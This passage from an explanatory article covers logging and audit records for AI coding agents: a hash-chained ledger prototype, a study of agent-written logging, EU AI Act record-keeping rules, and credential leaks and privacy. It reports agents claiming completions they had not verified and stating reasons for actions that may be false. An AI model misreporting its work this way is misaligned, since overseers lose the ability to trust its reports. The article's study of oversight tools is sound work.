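Each code depends on the previous one, so an old entry that has been changed no longer fits the codes that follow. Khan and K S altered one entry in the middle of their ledger, and the prototype detected the change. The chain protects entries only after Soei has stored them. Soei takes its data from session files that Copilot's scaffold writes, so an event missing from those files would also be missing from the ledger.

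Much of Soei is still a proposal. Khan and K S have yet to add test outcomes, exact file versions and a display for supervisors. They also propose that agents meet evidence thresholds before working with less supervision. They plan an experiment with at least 16 developers to test whether showing claims separately from evidence makes people accept fewer false completions.

### Whether agents write code that exposes its own faults

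Agents could help by writing programs that produce informative logs when something goes wrong. To test how well agents do this, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?*, removed the logging and similar code from 1,223 pieces of software in 18 projects and asked agents to restore it.

Agents were better at finding the right places for log statements than at choosing what to record. Without instructions about logging, GPT-5.5 had an F1 score of 0.551 for placement and 0.357 for content. Explicitly asking for better logging increased the average number of log statements from 2.1 to 4.9, but the content score fell to 0.260. Examples from the same file raised the content score to 0.383. This score compares the agent's words with those in the human-written version, so a useful message in different words could score badly.

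In a second experiment, three models each built 200 systems from written specifications. Each system consisted of several small programs that worked together. For each model's systems, Tao and colleagues planned 1,615 faults of 13 types, such as stopping a database, slowing a connection or changing a clock. They counted a fault as exposed only if a log message explicitly indicated that kind of failure.

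| Model | Systems that ran | Faults exposed | Faults exposed in systems that ran | Faults exposed with extra guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 151 of 200 | 4.95% | 6.56% | 13.62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 154 of 200 | 6.32% | 8.28% | 7.31% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 136 of 200 | 13.99% | 20.62% | 16.53% |

Most of the systems wrote logs, but these often recorded routine requests without showing what had failed. Faults that naturally cause an error message were easier to see. Across the three models, the logs exposed 27.5% of failures in an outside service but only 1.3% of clock errors. The guidance in the last column summarised lessons from about 200 code changes by experienced engineers. It helped GPT-5.5 most, but every model's logs still missed the large majority of faults.

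The rates may be somewhat too low because the search for fault messages used fixed patterns, and because some faults, such as extra processor load, might have had little effect on a system. Tao and colleagues didn't inject the same faults into systems written by people, so the experiment can't show whether human developers would have done better. It does show that an agent can write a lot of logging code without making failures easy to diagnose. An agent that instruments its own scaffold would need the same skill, so it might have the same weakness.

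### Why reasons have no outside record

An agent's action has to pass through other programs, and each can record it. When the revenue agent opened the January file, the model generated the request, the scaffold made the call, and the operating system gave access to the file. A false record of one step might conflict with the records of the others.

An agent's reason for an action may leave no trace outside the model except the agent's own statement of it. If the agent writes that it used the January rates because currencies had barely moved, AgentTrace could store that sentence as a cognitive record and AgentSight could capture it as it left the model. The two records would agree only because they copied the same statement.

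Overseers can use records the agent does not write to check the facts on which its stated reasons depend. If the agent wrote that it had compared January's rates with newer ones, a complete log could show that it never obtained newer rates. That would discredit the explanation, but finding the real one would require an experiment, such as replaying the step.

### Logs that other organisations keep

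Some events are visible only to other organisations. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made an early case for activity logs kept by companies that run agents for users and by providers of the tools those agents call. A company that runs an agent can record how a tool's response affects what the agent does next. A tool provider can record the effects of the agent's requests on its own service. In the revenue session, the exchange-rate provider could check whether the request had arrived, which is unclear from the agent's timeout.

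Chan and colleagues suggest more detailed logs for riskier uses, from short summaries up to a record of everything the agent does. They note that an agent's effects may appear long after it has stopped running, or when another agent continues its work, so investigators may need to combine old logs from several sources. They offer these ideas as options for further study, not for immediate adoption.

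The European Union has made some logging a legal duty, but it doesn't apply yet. The current text of *Article 12*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the logs must at least cover the times of each use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

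*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements after delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I. Most systems already on the market by those dates will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

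Article 19 of the Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep logs for at least six months unless other laws set a different period. *Record Keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, suggests logging input and output data, timestamps, expected outputs and any changes users make.

These rules apply to an agent depending on what it does, and they probably don't cover one that corrects a shop's revenue script. Article 12 also doesn't require systems to record their reasons or protect their logs with something like Soei's chain of codes. An investigator could therefore be unable to explain a compliant system's decision or rule out later changes to its log.

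### How logs have helped investigators

Detailed execution logs helped Anthropic's developers find out why their research agent was missing information. According to Ge and colleagues, the agent might have written poor search queries, chosen poor sources or run into failing tools, and each fault would have needed a different fix.

Investigators also need records from before anyone knew there was a problem. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some graders had read models' reasoning. It found this by searching past training runs, which would have been impossible without stored records. Khan and K S found that five distinct access tokens, which work like passwords, had leaked into the logs of 11 of their own sessions. They could tell from the logs which tokens needed replacing, but storing the tokens there had also created the risk.

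### Privacy, storage and reading time

Khan and K S found 1,326 records containing strings that looked like credentials, in 16 of the 45 sessions. Only 44 of these records were human prompts, and the rest were the agents' own messages and tool call details. Soei's ledger contained none, because the prototype discards messages, commands and file contents before storing anything. That protects the developer but also removes evidence. To check an agent's claim that "all tests pass" later, a reader needs at least the test command's result, which a logger could store as a number without keeping the full output.

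Logs can also expose the people who use agents, because the more an agent does on someone's behalf, the more a record of its activity reveals about that person's life or business. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend giving each reader only the detail they need. A regulator might first see totals or anonymous records, and see identifiable ones only with a specific justification. AgentSight would need particularly strict limits because it captures everything the agent and its model exchange.

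Storage is a smaller problem for text. Soei reduced about five months of one developer's sessions from 76.1 to 15.2 megabytes, and a laptop could check the whole chain in about a third of a second. How long to keep the records is harder to decide. When one session read a file that another had changed, the median gap between the sessions was 8.8 days. Some model providers promise customers not to keep logs, and Chan and colleagues mention one that deleted them after 72 hours. Deleting logs that soon is good for privacy, but it would usually prevent an investigator from tracing a fault in one session back to the earlier session that changed the file.

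The main constraint is the time people have to read the logs. At ten seconds per event, someone could read the 37 events from AgentSight's attack case in about six minutes, but the 3,153 from the six-agent project would take nearly nine hours. Checks like Soei's can help a developer choose what to read. If Khan's audit is representative, about 187 of the 224 flagged episodes were unverified, and the rules missed about 22 others. A developer who read only the flagged quarter of the episodes would find almost 90% of the unverified ones. But the audits covered just 30 episodes each, so the true share could be considerably lower.
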